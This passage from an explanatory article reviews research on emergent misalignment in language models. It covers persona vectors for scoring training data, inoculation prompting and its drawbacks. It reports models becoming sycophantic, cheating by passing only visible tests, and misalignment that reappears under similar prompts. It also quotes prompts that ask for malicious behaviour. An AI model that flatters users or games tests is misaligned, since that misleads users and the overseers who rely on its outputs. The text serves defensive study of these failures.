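Training on good examples afterwards did not reliably remove the problem either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small number of correct examples is enough to suppress emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues confirm that this works on standard questions, but after 10,000 good conversations their models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code. An imperfect filter creates a similar problem because it leaves a few bad examples among many good ones. Developers would need to test the model in contexts similar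 to the bad examples the filter missed, without knowing what those examples are.

### Estimating what a dataset will teach

Instead of reading the training text, developers can measure how the model itself responds to it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for this, persona vectors, in a 2025 collaboration with Anthropic. The model first answers a set of questions in a way that shows some trait, such as sycophancy, and then answers in a way that does not. Researchers record the network's internal activity during both sets of answers. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages:

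v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The only human input is a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can then steer the model by adding v to strengthen the trait or subtracting it to weaken it. Evans compares this to turning a knob, and warns that turning it too far produces gibberish.

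To estimate what a dataset would teach, developers run its examples through the model without training on them. For each one, they record the activity h and calculate

score = h · v / ‖v‖

A dataset whose replies average 3.5 on the sycophancy vector is more likely to make a model sycophantic than one whose replies average 2.0 (invented numbers). Chen and colleagues tried this on real conversations between users and chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to every dataset used to train a model, from the first stage to the last. The researchers first checked their sycophancy vector by using it to make the model more and less sycophantic, but they still call a high score only "suggestive" evidence that a dataset strengthens the trait.

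The model has to process every example once, which takes much less compute than training on the data to see the effect. The greater limitation is that developers must name the trait in advance. Nobody training a model on bird names would think to measure whether it acts as if it were in the 19th century. The vectors can also be poor measures of the traits they are named after. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used a sycophancy vector to separate advice centered on pushback from advice with none. The vector scored 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

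Related measurements can help at other stages. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify a subliminally acquired trait from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. This method can detect the trait only after training, but it can be used before the model is released.

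### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors during training, pushing the model *towards* the unwanted trait so that the training data would shift it less in that direction. Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, does something similar through the prompt. Developers leave the replies in the training data unchanged, but add an instruction to each example that asks for the bad behaviour found in the replies. They then fine-tune as usual and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Like a control token, the instruction gives the model something to associate with the behaviour, but developers don't have to label which examples are bad.

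Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

They suggest that the instruction makes the replies less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the loss function, because maximum-likelihood training raises the network's score for a token with probability p in proportion to 1 − p. In an invented example, an insult has a probability of 2% after an ordinary message and 70% after a request to be rude. Adding the request reduces 1 − p from 0.98 to 0.30, and the model can learn the remaining change as a response to the request.

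Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran the most relevant test for dialogue models. They took 24,000 posts and replies from a Reddit community where people invite others to change their minds, and chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such replies, with an inoculation prompt added to the training instructions. For comparison, they trained the same model without one and asked it to be respectful only during testing. Four of the five inoculation prompts led to less harassment than the comparison, and to slightly more persuasive replies. Strongly worded prompts, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", worked better than mild ones. The prompt that failed asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation tool.

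Wichers and colleagues had similar success with three other problems. In one, they trained a model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the visible test. With the two best prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before the training. Tan and colleagues found that a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about bad taste. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. Early results suggest that inoculation also reduces subliminal learning.

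The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In a task where the model learned to praise users' correct maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying each prompt on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of the settings they tested, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt brought out correlated with its success at 0.57 to 0.90. The method fails if the model does not follow the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because models with safety training refused.

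Inoculation has other drawbacks. As with persona vectors, developers must know in advance what they want to prevent. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when asked to. When the team applied the method to harmless Reddit data, the model became worse at following instructions. Early experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

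The most serious problem is that the bad behaviour can remain in the model and reappear when it gets a similar prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested inoculated models and found that the misalignment returned with the inoculation prompt and with harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. A developer who inoculates a chatbot against rudeness by asking for rude replies might therefore make it ruder when a customer's system prompt asks it to be polite, though nobody has tested this case. The misalignment was less frequent when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but it did not disappear. Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting to train its production models, and that training probably meets both conditions.
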